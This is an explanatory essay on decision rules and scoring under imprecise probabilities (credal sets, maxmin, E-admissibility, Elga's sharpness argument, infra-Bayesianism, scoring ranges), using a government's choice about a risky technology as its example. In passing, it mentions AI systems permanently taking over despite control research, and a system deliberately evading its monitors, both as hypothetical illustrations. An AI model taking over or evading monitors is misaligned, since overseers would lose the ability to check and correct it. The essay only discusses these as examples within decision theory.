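Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a rule in 2005 that takes account of every member of the set and gives more influence to the bad cases. You give each probability function p a weight μ(p), with the weights adding up to 1, and calculate

V(f) = sum of μ(p) × φ(E_p(f)) over all p in the set.

The function φ rises more slowly as the expected payoff increases, so a gain under one probability distribution in the set doesn't make up for an equal loss under another. The more sharply φ bends, the stronger the aversion to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary expected utility.

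Suppose the government gives a weight of 0.9 to a probability of 0.01 and a weight of 0.1 to a probability of 0.30, and uses φ(x) = −e^(−ax), where a higher a means more aversion. The table converts V back into the sure payoff that is equally good.

| Aversion | Proceed | Safeguards | Halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 5.7 | 4.2 | 0 |
| a = 0.1 | −3.1 | 3.1 | 0 |
| a = 0.5 | −18.4 | −3.2 | 0 |

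As the aversion a increases, the choice moves from proceeding, to safeguards, to halting, and the rule approaches maxmin when a is very high. The rule is less abrupt than maxmin, but it needs weights on the probabilities, and people who adopt a credal set usually say they have no grounds for such weights. If the government could defend the weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it could also use them to average the two probabilities to 0.039 and proceed.

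### Converting to one probability first

Some users of belief functions convert the masses to a single probability and then maximise expected utility. The pignistic probability of catastrophe, which splits the uncommitted mass equally, is 0.01 + 0.145 = 0.155. This gives expected payoffs of −7.05 for proceeding, −1.13 for safeguards and 0 for halting, so the government halts. The normalised-belief probability, which ignores the uncommitted mass, is 0.01/0.71 = 0.014. This gives proceeding an expected payoff of 8.45, compared with 5.35 for safeguards, so the government proceeds.

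As with the die, the pignistic probability depends on how the possible answers are listed, and here the list can change which option the method picks. If the government divides "no catastrophe" into three kinds of harmless outcome, the probability of catastrophe falls to 0.01 + 0.29/4 = 0.0825, and safeguards become the best option. Denœux cites a result by Nic Wilson that the method's expected payoff ranges between the worst case and the best case across all the ways of splitting the answers more finely. Listing the answers is therefore an implicit choice much like choosing Hurwicz's α.

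Shafer wanted to avoid utilities as well as single probabilities. He thought people construct goals more easily than utilities, and he scored an option by adding, for each goal, the goal's weight times the sum of its Belief and Plausibility. Suppose the two goals are to avoid a disaster and to gain a safe new technology. If the government proceeds, each goal has a Belief of 0.70 and a Plausibility of 0.99, for a sum of 1.69. If it halts, it is certain to achieve the first goal, for a sum of 2, and certain to miss the second, for a sum of 0. Halting scores higher if avoiding disaster has more than about 5.5 times the weight of gaining the technology.

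So one triplet can lead to halting (maxmin, or the pignistic probability), to safeguards (minimax regret over the credal set) or to proceeding (best cases, or the normalised-belief probability). Even if the government spent months representing its ignorance faithfully, its choice of rule or conversion could still decide the action. The results differ because the range includes 0.0625 and 0.13, where the best option changes. If the range were 0.01 to 0.05, all the rules that use these payoffs would lead to proceeding, and if it were 0.15 to 0.30, they would all lead to halting.

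### Who decides which extremes to include?

In the example, maxmin gives the same result as treating 0.30 as the true probability, and the lower limit has no effect. Suppose nine experts give probabilities between 0.01 and 0.05, and the government forms its credal set from their estimates. Under maxmin, it proceeds. If a tenth expert says 0.30, it halts, and it would still halt if 99 experts had given the lower estimates.

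Minimax regret is also sensitive to the limits. If the upper limit rises from 0.30 to 0.33, the largest regret for safeguards becomes 9.18, above the 8.9 for halting, so the government halts. Someone who wants a particular decision may therefore get it by arguing over a few percentage points at the edge of the range, where the evidence is weakest.

Defenders of maxmin can reply that a credal set should contain only the probabilities that the evidence allows, so the tenth expert's estimate belongs in it only if it is reasonable. This is right in principle, but it can be hard to judge which estimates are reasonable. You can test a proposed probability for a bent coin by tossing the coin, but when a technology has no comparable past cases, the evidence may not show whether 0.30 is reasonable.

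Mogensen also objects that maxmin requires people to act as if the worst estimate for each option were correct, when rationality at most permits such pessimism. This objection seems strong against the claim that reason requires maxmin, but it is weaker against an institution that chooses the rule, for example because its job is to prevent disasters.

### Can a permissive rule leave no guidance?

If all three options are permissible, the government has learned nothing about which to choose. The philosopher Jon Williamson argued that credal sets lead to paralysis for this reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that one purpose of these models is to represent options that you can't compare, so this result is unsurprising.

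Being unable to compare two options is different from finding them equally good. If you are indifferent between two jobs, an extra dollar of pay should make you prefer the one that offers it. In the example, raising both payoffs for safeguards by 0.1 leaves all three options E-admissible, so the rule still does not select one. The rule would, however, exclude a rushed version of the technology with payoffs of 8 and −120, which is worse than proceeding at every probability. Research would help most if it could establish whether the probability is above or below 0.0625 or 0.13.

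Mogensen's paper describes a more serious case, a choice between two charities. Make-A-Wish spends an average of about $7,500 to grant a wish to a seriously ill child. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for bed nets. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that nets achieve something as good as saving a young child's life for between $757 and $3,197. The nets seem the obvious choice if you want to do the most good.

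But saving lives also affects population size. Studies differ on how much lower child mortality reduces births, and a larger population could bring more innovation or more environmental damage. These effects might slightly change the risk of human extinction, and if the future could contain an enormous number of people, a tiny change in that risk outweighs everything else. Mogensen argues that a reasonable credal set will therefore include some probability functions on which Make-A-Wish does more good. Maximality then doesn't require you to prefer the nets.

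E-admissibility gives the same result when there are only two options, but with more options it might rule out Make-A-Wish. On a probability function where nets do harm by increasing the population, a family-planning charity would presumably have higher expected value than Make-A-Wish. If at least one charity has higher expected value than Make-A-Wish on each probability function, Make-A-Wish is never the best option and E-admissibility forbids it. Mogensen is not sure that suitable charities exist, because their side effects are also uncertain.

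Mogensen admits to having no proof that the credal set must be so wide, and relies partly on intuition. Mogensen is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are correct, but knows of no decision theory that supports them while also giving proper weight to the long-term future and taking the uncertainty seriously.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, extends the problem to outcomes that nobody has thought of or that people can describe only roughly. One example is research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems in check even if they have the wrong goals. DiGiovanni supposes that this research changes the probability that such systems permanently take over by somewhere between −0.02 and +0.01. It might raise the probability by making companies complacent, for instance. When DiGiovanni combines this range with similar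 ones for other outcomes, the research is beneficial on some assumptions and harmful on others. The numbers are only illustrative, and DiGiovanni describes them as "pulled out of thin air".

DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness* that not knowing whether an action's unknown effects are good or bad overall doesn't make them cancel out exactly. Discovering a new effect should also change what you expect from those still undiscovered, which breaks the symmetry. This is a good argument against exact cancelling, but it doesn't show how wide the range should be. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, for example, don't think any reasonable credal set contains a probability function on which work to reduce AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100.

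The dispute is therefore mostly about how wide the range should be, and less about the rule. DiGiovanni accepts that people can often judge a decision's local effects well enough. A regulator responsible for the next 20 years has far fewer unknown effects to consider than someone trying to count every consequence for all time. DiGiovanni also holds that when people can't rank two actions by their total consequences, they can still choose on other grounds, such as honesty or compassion.

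*defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, an essay written in reply to DiGiovanni, rejects maximality instead. Its author argued in the discussion that the edge of a credal set is vague, yet moving it slightly can completely change maximality's answer. For example, the government must halt if its range is 0.14 to 0.30, but may also choose safeguards if the range is 0.13 to 0.30. Permissive rules therefore depend on the extremes too, although adding an extreme can only remove advice, not reverse it.

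The author suggested ranking options by the midpoint of their expected payoffs, which is Hurwicz's rule with α = 1/2. The midpoints move only slightly when the edge moves slightly. But a judge of the essay competition objected that adding the same background consequences to two options can reverse their ranking. The author gave an example with two options, A and B, and a background event Z that happens whichever you choose. The columns show expected payoffs under four probability functions.

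| | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 to 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 to 0 |
| A with Z | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 to 0 |
| B with Z | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 to 1 |

Without Z, A is better at both ends of the range, and with Z, B is. The reversal therefore occurs for every value of α, including the one that gives maxmin. The author replied that this may be reasonable, since the background affects the two totals differently. Z works like insurance for B, because it does well where B does worst. But the reversal also means that you can't rank two policies without a view of everything else that might happen, which an ignorant person lacks. Maximality and E-admissibility don't have this problem, because adding Z leaves the difference between A and B unchanged under each probability function.

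In June 2026, Tremlett and Aldred offered a prize of up to $50,000 for an original solution to this kind of cluelessness or a critique strong enough to change the debate (*Announcing*, 2026).

### Options that do tolerably in many cases

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making, a method for finding options that perform acceptably under many different assumptions. Analysts run a computer model of each option hundreds or thousands of times with different inputs to find the conditions in which it fails. They then redesign the option to cope with those conditions and test it again. A related method, info-gap theory, measures how far an estimate can be wrong before an option becomes unacceptable. In the example, proceeding has a positive expected payoff up to a probability of 0.09, and safeguards have one up to 0.13.

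Suppose the government tests its options at 30 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.30 in steps of 0.01. It calls an option tolerable if its expected payoff is within a fixed distance of the best available.

| Option | Tolerable cases, within 5 of the best | Tolerable cases, within 8 of the best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proceed | 13 | 16 |
| Safeguards | 23 | 30 |
| Halt | 26 | 29 |

Halting is tolerable in more cases than any other option under the stricter standard, while safeguards are tolerable in every case under the looser one. The analyst therefore has to choose a standard of what is tolerable, because the evidence doesn't supply one. Counting cases also treats them as equally likely, unless the analyst only wants to know whether an option ever fails.

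Redesigning an option is often more useful than the count. Safeguards do badly when the probability of catastrophe is high, so the government might add monitoring and a plan to stop at the first sign of trouble. Suppose the monitored version has a payoff of 5 without a catastrophe and −15 with one. Its expected payoff is then never more than 4.1 below that of the best of the four options, and plain safeguards are no longer E-admissible. Maxmin still leads to halting, but only by a margin of 1, because the worst expected payoff is −1 for the monitored version and 0 for halting.

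This robustness lowers the payoff if the technology is harmless, because the government gets 5 instead of the 10 it would get by proceeding. The analysis also takes a lot of resources and needs a model good enough to show where an option fails. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) leaves robust decision making and info-gap theory out of its main comparison because it reviews methods commonly used in day-to-day risk management. Both methods test only the cases that somebody thought to include. In the example, monitoring helps only if a warning sign appears before the catastrophe, and with a hard-to-test technology there may not be one.

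## Does rationality require a single probability?

A government that could settle on one probability of catastrophe could maximise expected utility, without having to choose among maxmin, minimax regret and the other rules for ranges. Many philosophers think that rationality requires a single probability for every statement, however little evidence there is. Three classic arguments support this view, but each has a premise that defenders of probability ranges reject.

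### One price, one ranking, one number

Bruno de Finetti defined your credence in a statement as the single price at which you would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. Suppose your prices for tickets on "toxic" and "harmless" are 60 cents each. A bookmaker can sell you both for $1.20, and since exactly one of them pays out, you lose 20 cents either way. If your prices are 40 cents each, the bookmaker can buy both from you for 80 cents and collect $1, so you lose 20 cents again. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that your prices are safe from Dutch books exactly when they obey the rules of probability.

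The argument assumes that you buy and sell at the same price. With Walley's separate prices, you might buy the ticket on "toxic" at 20 cents and sell it at 60. For "harmless", the matching prices are 40 and 80 cents. If you buy both tickets, you pay 60 cents and receive $1. If you sell both, you receive $1.40 and pay out $1.

No more complex combination of bets can guarantee you a loss either. Under any probability function in your credal set, each ticket you buy costs no more than its expected value, and each ticket you sell brings in at least its expected value. Your bets together therefore can't have a negative expected payoff under that function, as they would if they guaranteed a loss, because a guaranteed loss has a negative expected payoff under every probability function.

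Separate buying and selling prices also let you refuse both sides of a bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone with a single price always has to find at least one side acceptable, because if one side is worth −$2 to them, the other is worth $2.

One of the axioms behind Savage's theorem is that your preferences are complete, meaning that for any two bets you prefer one or are indifferent between them. Suppose you prefer the ticket on "toxic" to a lottery ticket with a 20% chance of $1, but not to one with a 60% chance, which you like better. For the chances in between, you have no view. Your preferences are then incomplete, so the theorem doesn't apply to you. But if you filled in the missing preferences in any way that satisfies the axioms, the theorem would give "toxic" a single probability between 0.2 and 0.6. The probabilities you could get by filling them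 in different ways form a credal set.

The philosopher Mark Kaplan took roughly this position. He thought that someone who fills the gaps without good evidence is "not giving evidence its due", and he didn't regard the gaps as a human weakness that an ideal reasoner would overcome.

You can also keep completeness, which requires ranking every pair of options, and reject the sure-thing principle. Maxmin does this, and it follows from other axioms that also look natural. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) cites this derivation in support of agents that hold a convex set of probabilities and choose by the worst case.

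The physicist Richard Cox published an argument in 1946 that mentions neither bets nor preferences. He assumed that a single number measures how plausible a statement is, given what you know. He also assumed that the number for "not A" depends only on the number for A, and that the number for "A and B" depends only on the number for A and the number for B given A. You can reach "A and B and C" by adding C to "A and B" or by adding "B and C" to A, and the two results have to agree. With some technical assumptions, this is possible only if the numbers, after a change of scale, multiply as probabilities do. The numbers for A and "not A" then have to add up to 1. (The technical assumptions matter. In 1999 Joseph Halpern gave a counterexample with finitely many possibilities.)

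Belief functions violate Cox's assumption that the number given to a statement determines the number given to its negation. Betty's testimony gives "no limb fell" a Belief of 0 and its negation a Belief of 0.9. For the untested chemical, "toxic" also has a Belief of 0, but so does its negation. Someone who uses belief functions will say that Cox was wrong to start with one number per statement, because a statement needs two, a Belief and a Plausibility.

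### Elga's two bets

An opponent of precise credences can accept all of this mathematics and still refuse to name a single price for a bet, rank every pair of bets or give a single probability. To show that refusing is irrational, a defender of precise credences needs a case in which it does some harm. Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) offered such a case, which philosophers often present with a coin of unknown bias.

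Someone offers you bet A and, immediately afterwards, bet B. You know in advance that you will be offered both, you learn nothing about the coin in between, and you care only about money. Suppose your probability for heads ranges from 0.1 to 0.8.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected payoff at 0.1 | Expected payoff at 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bet A | −$10 | $15 | $12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | $15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | $10 |
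| Both | $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

It seems foolish to refuse both bets, because together they guarantee $5. Someone with a precise credence would never refuse both, since bet A has a positive expected payoff if the probability of heads is below 0.6, and bet B does if it is above 0.4. With a range of 0.1 to 0.8, the expected payoff of each bet could be positive or negative. Permissive rules such as E-admissibility then let you refuse A and later B, which leaves you with nothing.

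Elga considered several ways to avoid this problem and rejected them all. One was to bet as if the probability were 0.45, the middle of your range. He rejected it because evidence too thin to justify a credence of exactly 0.45 is also too thin to justify valuing a ticket that might pay $100 at exactly $45.

Or refusing A might narrow your range to between 0.6 and 0.8, which would make B attractive. By the same reasoning, though, putting on a rain poncho would make you more confident that it will rain.

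Perhaps refusing A commits you to a plan to accept B. Elga answered with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Accepting B has the same consequences for her whether she has just refused A or was never offered it, and her beliefs about the coin are also the same. It is hard to see why rationality would require her to accept B only if she has refused A.

The argument depends on the premise that it is irrational to refuse both bets. Elga gave no further argument for this premise and only asked readers to imagine someone refusing both. Levi had already considered a similar case and accepted that a rational person might refuse both.

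### The correction and the replies

In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga conceded that maxmin escapes the argument. Teddy Seidenfeld had pressed closely related points in correspondence, and Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, made the case in print. It depends on foreseeing your own choices:

- If you accept A, you will then accept B, because both bets together give you $5 for certain, while A alone has a worst expected payoff of −$5.
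- If you refuse A, you will then refuse B, because B alone has a worst expected payoff of −$7.50, and you will end up with nothing.

At the start, you are therefore choosing between $5 and nothing, so maxmin tells you to accept A.

Chandler proved in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that this works for any range if you know your own credal set, remember what you chose, and are certain that you will choose rationally later and that your opinion about the coin won't change. If your lowest probability for heads is above 0.4, you may refuse A, but you will then accept B. Otherwise, you will accept A.

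E-admissibility still permits refusing both bets, even under Chandler's conditions. A committee member who gives heads a probability of 0.8, and who expects you to accept B later, prefers that you refuse A, because B alone is worth $10 to that member and both bets together are worth only $5. Once you have refused A, a member who gives heads a probability of 0.1 prefers that you refuse B. Each refusal is best according to some member, but every member prefers accepting both bets to accepting neither. If you were offered all four combinations at once, E-admissibility would rule out "neither". But in Elga's case you decide on the bets one at a time, so the usual principle against choosing a dominated option doesn't apply.

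Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, replied that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that permissive rules can be reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also by Bradley, adds that Elga's argument would prove too much, since similar reasoning would show that no two goods are ever incomparable. This reply seems strong when you learn about the second bet only after refusing the first. It is less convincing in Elga's case, where you know you are passing up $5 and could avoid it by planning ahead.

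Elga also corrected a claim about the midpoint rule, after Sarah Moss pointed out that people who follow it don't always bet as if they had one probability. The fusion example shows how this can happen. The ranges for "early", "middle" and "late" were 0 to 0.3, 0.2 to 1, and 0 to 0.8. Their midpoints, 0.15, 0.6 and 0.4, add up to 1.15. Someone who used them as prices for three separate tickets would pay $1.15 for a certain $1, a guaranteed loss known as a Dutch book.

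A July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, cites Elga's original argument as a reason not to worry about the kind of cluelessness that DiGiovanni describes. But Elga said that the same evidence might permit several different precise credences. Two reasonable donors could then both have precise credences and still disagree about whether bed nets do more good than granting wishes. Even if Elga is right that each donor must have precise credences, his argument doesn't determine which ones.

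### Plans that survive new evidence

Maxmin avoids Elga's trap but can lead to other odd choices. Elga notes that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, which Seidenfeld seems to have been the first to show.

In White's painted coin example, looking at the side facing up widens your credence in heads from 1/2 to the whole interval [0, 1]. Suppose you can choose between $4 and a ticket that pays $10 if the coin landed heads. If you don't look, every member of your committee values the ticket at $5, so you take it. If you look, the ticket's worst expected payoff falls to 0 whichever side you see, so you take the $4. Knowing this in advance, you would pay up to $1 not to look. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility for someone with precise credences.

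Before you look at the evidence, the best plan is to take the ticket whatever you see, but once you have looked, you abandon the plan. Economists and computer scientists call an updating method dynamically consistent if it never makes you abandon a plan in this way.

Infra-Bayesianism is one attempt to make worst-case choice dynamically consistent. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, had most of the ideas and developed them with Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor. They wanted a theory of how an agent can learn when the world is too complex for any of its hypotheses to describe exactly. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* uses a game to explain their method of updating. You see the toss of a fair coin and then say "heads" or "tails". There are two hypotheses about the rewards, and you have no probability for either.

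- Under COPY, you get 1 if you name the side that came up and 0 if you don't.
- Under REVERSE HEADS, you get 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever you say. If it lands heads, you get 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

The best plan by the worst-case standard is to say "tails" however the coin lands, which has an expected reward of 0.5 under COPY and 0.75 under REVERSE HEADS. But if the coin lands heads and you update each hypothesis separately, considering only what can still happen, "heads" and "tails" both have a worst case of 0, so you no longer have a reason to follow the plan.

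The remedy is to keep a record of what each hypothesis had promised you if the coin had landed tails. Each hypothesis then values an action as

λ × (expected reward from here on) + b,

where λ is the probability it gave to what you saw, and b is the expected reward it assigned to the outcomes you can now rule out. Here λ is 0.5. COPY has a b of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and REVERSE HEADS has a b of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

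| After the coin lands heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Say "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

"Tails" is best again, as you had planned. The full method also rescales the values without changing their order. With the painted coin, the same record leads you to take the $10 ticket even after you look, so you have no reason to pay to avoid looking.

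The drawback is that your updated state depends on your goals and on what you would have done if things had turned out differently. Suppose you had foolishly planned to say "heads" if the coin landed tails. The b for COPY would then be 0, and after the coin lands heads, saying "heads" has a worst case of 0.25 and saying "tails" has a worst case of 0. You should now say "heads", although the coin and the rewards still available are the same as before. Elga objected to this in Sally's case. Someone who thinks that only future consequences matter will find it just as strange here, while someone who cares about having a good overall plan may think it is worth accepting.

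*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working infra-Bayesian agent. In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, it had lower worst-case regret than standard learning agents. If it has only one hypothesis, or has probabilities for all its hypotheses, it updates as a Bayesian would. So far, it handles only simple problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state.

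### The practical case for one number

Elga's thesis is about perfectly rational agents. In practice, people more often dispute whether it makes sense to give a probability at all for a one-off event. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) that it does. People might call both a crewed trip to Pluto by 2050 and one to the Andromeda galaxy "very unlikely", but the trip to Pluto is far more likely. Percentages can express such differences without a long list of adjectives.

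Alexander also points to Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. If they say that a president has a 17% chance of being impeached, an oil trader will do better in the long run by using that figure than by using a random one. If someone insists that the 17% isn't really a probability, Alexander is happy to call it a "shmrobability", as long as they treat it like a probability.

These are good arguments against refusing to give numbers but much weaker ones against giving ranges, since "between 5% and 25%" is also clearer than "unlikely". The oil trader can trust Samotsvety because the team has a record on similar questions, but no one has a record on whether AI will destroy humanity. Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly, but thinks a probability is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

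According to Alexander, someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. People object to this figure because they do know something, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world. The June 2024 podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* answered all five of Alexander's arguments. One problem with the 50% figure is that it depends on how you list the possibilities, such as whether you split "toxic to fish" into "toxic to all fish" and "toxic to only some fish".

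Alexander thinks a probability of 50% doesn't have to show whether it is based on a lot of evidence or none, because anyone who wants to know can ask. That works in conversation, but someone reading a table of experts' estimates can't ask the experts.

Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends volunteering this information. If your best guess is 0.37, you shouldn't blur it to "fairly unlikely". You should give the 0.37 and say how resilient it is, meaning how far you expect it to move. For example, you might put the chance of a famine in South Sudan this year at 12% and add that you would expect to move by 6 percentage points if you spent another five hours on the question. Or you might say that you are 95% sure that the median estimate of a group of top forecasters would be between 0% and 45%. You can check later how good you are at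 predicting such changes. (A Bayesian can expect to move, but not in a particular direction. If you expected to end up higher on average, you should already have raised your estimate.)

Lewis thinks you should use the unrounded estimate if you have to decide right away, because it is likely to be at least slightly more accurate than a rounded one. This assumes that the extra digit carries some information, which is easier to check for forecasts of famine than for forecasts of human extinction.

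You can give still more detail by reporting a distribution over probabilities. Suppose engineers install a new type of valve in two plants and put the chance that each valve fails at 12%. They might be sure that the failure rate is 12%, or they might give a 90% chance that it is 6% and a 10% chance that it is 66%, because of a possible design flaw. The average is 12% either way. But if the valves fail independently once the rate is known, the chance that both fail is 0.12² ≈ 1.4% in the first case and (0.9 × 0.06²) + (0.1 × 0.66²) ≈ 4.7% in the second.

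You can also use the distribution to calculate how much research is worth. The government that gave a weight of 0.9 to a 0.01 probability of catastrophe and 0.1 to a probability of 0.30 has an expected payoff of 5.7 if it proceeds. If research could reveal which probability is right, the government would proceed if it was 0.01 and halt if it was 0.30, for an expected payoff of 0.9 × 8.9 = 8.0. The research is therefore worth up to 2.3 units. If the government were sure that the probability was the average, 0.039, the research would be worth nothing.

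A Bayesian can represent much of what people want from a range. But for a single bet with no chance to learn more, only the average probability matters. A Bayesian should be indifferent between betting on heads with a fair coin and with a coin of unknown bias if the average probability of heads is 50% for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that resilience therefore can't justify preferring the fair coin, though many people show a similar preference in Ellsberg's experiments. One could give resilient probabilities extra weight in decisions, but that would depart from standard theory as much as credal sets do. Whether the Bayesian's indifference is a flaw depends on whether you think it's reasonable to prefer the fair coin.

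Advocates of imprecision can also object that they see no grounds for the weights in such a distribution, as they do for the weights in smooth ambiguity aversion. A forecast of how far your estimate will move can mislead too. If no further evidence about a technology is likely to appear, five more hours of work may barely change your estimate, even if it began as a guess. Lewis's comparison with a better forecaster helps only if some forecasters are better at that kind of question. Saying how far particular findings would change your estimate is safer, because that is informative even if nobody ever makes those findings. For example, you could say what you would think if a system deliberately evaded its monitors.

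## Can a forecast given as a range be scored?

People can score a single probability once they know the outcome, and some scoring methods reward forecasters for reporting what they actually believe. Nobody has found an equally good way to score a range, and there are proofs that several natural requirements for such a method contradict each other.

### How a score can reward honesty

The Brier score, which weather forecasters use, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better for both.

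Say your credence in rain tomorrow is 0.7, and you are tempted to report 0.9 to sound more decisive.

| Report | Brier penalty if it rains | Brier penalty if it stays dry | Expected Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.76 |

By your own lights, you do better under both scores if you report 0.7. In general, if your credence is p and you report q, your expected Brier penalty is

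p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term (q − p)² is the extra penalty you expect from misreporting, and it is zero only if q = p. A scoring rule is proper if you expect to do best by reporting your true credence, and strictly proper if you expect every other report to do worse. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper, as *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013) notes. Some natural penalties are not proper, such as the absolute distance between forecast and outcome. If your credence is 0.7, you expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1, so you would do better to exaggerate.

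The two scores differ most when an unlikely event happens. If you gave the event one chance in a thousand, your logarithmic penalty is 6.9. If you gave it one in a million, the penalty is 13.8. The Brier penalty is almost exactly 1 in both cases. If you gave the event no chance at all, the logarithmic penalty is infinite.

The other term, p(1 − p), depends on how uncertain the event is. According to the same paper, which is about a medical expert system, a disease without clear-cut symptoms leads to many probabilities near 0.5 and therefore to poor scores. A bad score can result from hard questions rather than a bad forecaster, so it is best to compare forecasters on the same questions.

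### The forecaster who is never wrong

Forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply, for example if it rains on seven out of ten days with a forecast of 0.7. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) extends this test to ranges. The number of events must be at least the sum of the lower limits and at most the sum of the upper limits. Ten forecasts of 0.2 to 0.4 pass if it rains on two, three or four of the days. But a forecaster who gives a range of 0 to 1 every day always passes, even though that range gives no information about the chance of rain.

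A useful score therefore has to account for width as well as error. If a penalty for width is added to the Brier score of the range's midpoint, nobody has a reason to report a range, because the midpoint alone gets the same Brier score without the penalty. If width is rewarded instead, to encourage people to admit they are unsure, 0 to 0.8 always beats 0.3 to 0.5, which has the same midpoint. Under either scheme, the width that scores best doesn't depend on how unsure the forecaster is. The paper on the medical expert system avoided this problem by converting the imprecise assessments into precise ones before scoring them, so it didn't grade their width.

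### Two numbers in, one number out

In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld and the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no continuous, strictly proper scoring rule with real-number scores exists for forecasts that consist of a lower and an upper probability. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring imprecise credences*, generalised the result. They showed that these six assumptions are inconsistent:

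- Imprecision: a belief about a statement is a set of numbers between 0 and 1, and every range is a possible belief.
- Quantifiability: a single number measures how inaccurate a belief is.
- Extensionality: that number depends only on the belief and on whether the statement is true.
- Continuity: similar ranges get similar penalties.
- Admissibility: if you regard a belief as rational, you also regard as rational any belief that is at least as accurate whatever the truth is.
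- Strict immodesty: if your own belief is rational, it is the only one you regard as rational.

"Rational" here means rational as far as accuracy is concerned. Strict immodesty plays the role of strict propriety.

To see why the assumptions conflict, suppose two different ranges get the same penalty if the statement is true. One of them must do at least as well as the other if the statement is false, and therefore whatever the truth is. Anyone who holds the other range then has to regard this one as rational too, which strict immodesty forbids. So no two ranges can get the same penalty if the statement is true.

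A continuous score can't provide that. A forecast can move gradually from 0.1–0.5 to 0.3–0.7 by raising the lower limit first, going through 0.3–0.5, or the upper limit first, going through 0.1–0.7. If the penalty for a true statement is 0.6 at the start and 0.3 at the end, it has to pass through 0.45 on both routes. The routes share no range except at their ends, so two different ranges get a penalty of 0.45. With single probabilities there is only one direct route from 0.1 to 0.3, so the Brier score doesn't have this problem.

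Seidenfeld and his co-authors assumed that people with precise credences maximise expected utility. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler don't need this assumption, and they also allow infinite penalties. Giving up continuity is unattractive, because the score would have to jump suddenly within every collection of similar ranges, however similar they were. The theorem also applies to belief functions. A confidence triplet [C, N, I] has two free numbers, like a range, so it has the same problem.

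The philosopher James Joyce would give up quantifiability, the assumption that a single number can measure a belief's inaccuracy. If a belief is a range, perhaps its inaccuracy is a range too. But then you often can't say which of two forecasts was more accurate. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.2–0.6 has Brier penalties from 0.16 to 0.64, and a forecast of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25, which lies within that range.

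Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would give up strict immodesty and require only that you count your own belief among the rational ones. From this and a few other conditions, such as that adding less accurate numbers to a range can't improve its score, they prove that every range gets the same penalty as some single number inside it. A forecast of 0–1 might get the same penalty as 0.5. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy therefore has no reason to report a range instead of a single number.

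This doesn't trouble them, because they think the case for ranges comes from the quality of the evidence. In their example, Alison, a historian, knows that the US president Chester Arthur had mutton chops, while Bill thinks that all nineteenth-century presidents did. They are equally accurate about Arthur, though Alison has much better evidence. That seems right, but it means that anyone who pays for forecasts has no way to tell a carefully judged range from a careless one.

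### Scoring by the decisions that follow

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, score a range by the loss to someone who acts on it. They assume this person follows the maxmin rule, which here means choosing the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss. They also assume that the chance of the event itself varies within some set, and they judge forecasts by the worst expected loss over that set.

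Suppose the chance of rain varies unpredictably between 0.2 and 0.6. A walker loses 10 if it rains and they have no umbrella, and loses 5 by carrying one. A gardener loses 10 if it stays dry and the plants have had no water, and loses 6 by watering them. Given the range 0.2–0.6, the walker's expected loss without an umbrella could be as high as 6, so they carry one. The gardener's expected loss without watering could be as high as 8, so they water the plants. No single probability leads to both choices, because the walker carries the umbrella only if the probability is above 0.5 and the gardener waters only if it is below 0.4. But if the walker is the only user, a forecast of 0.55 works as well as the range.

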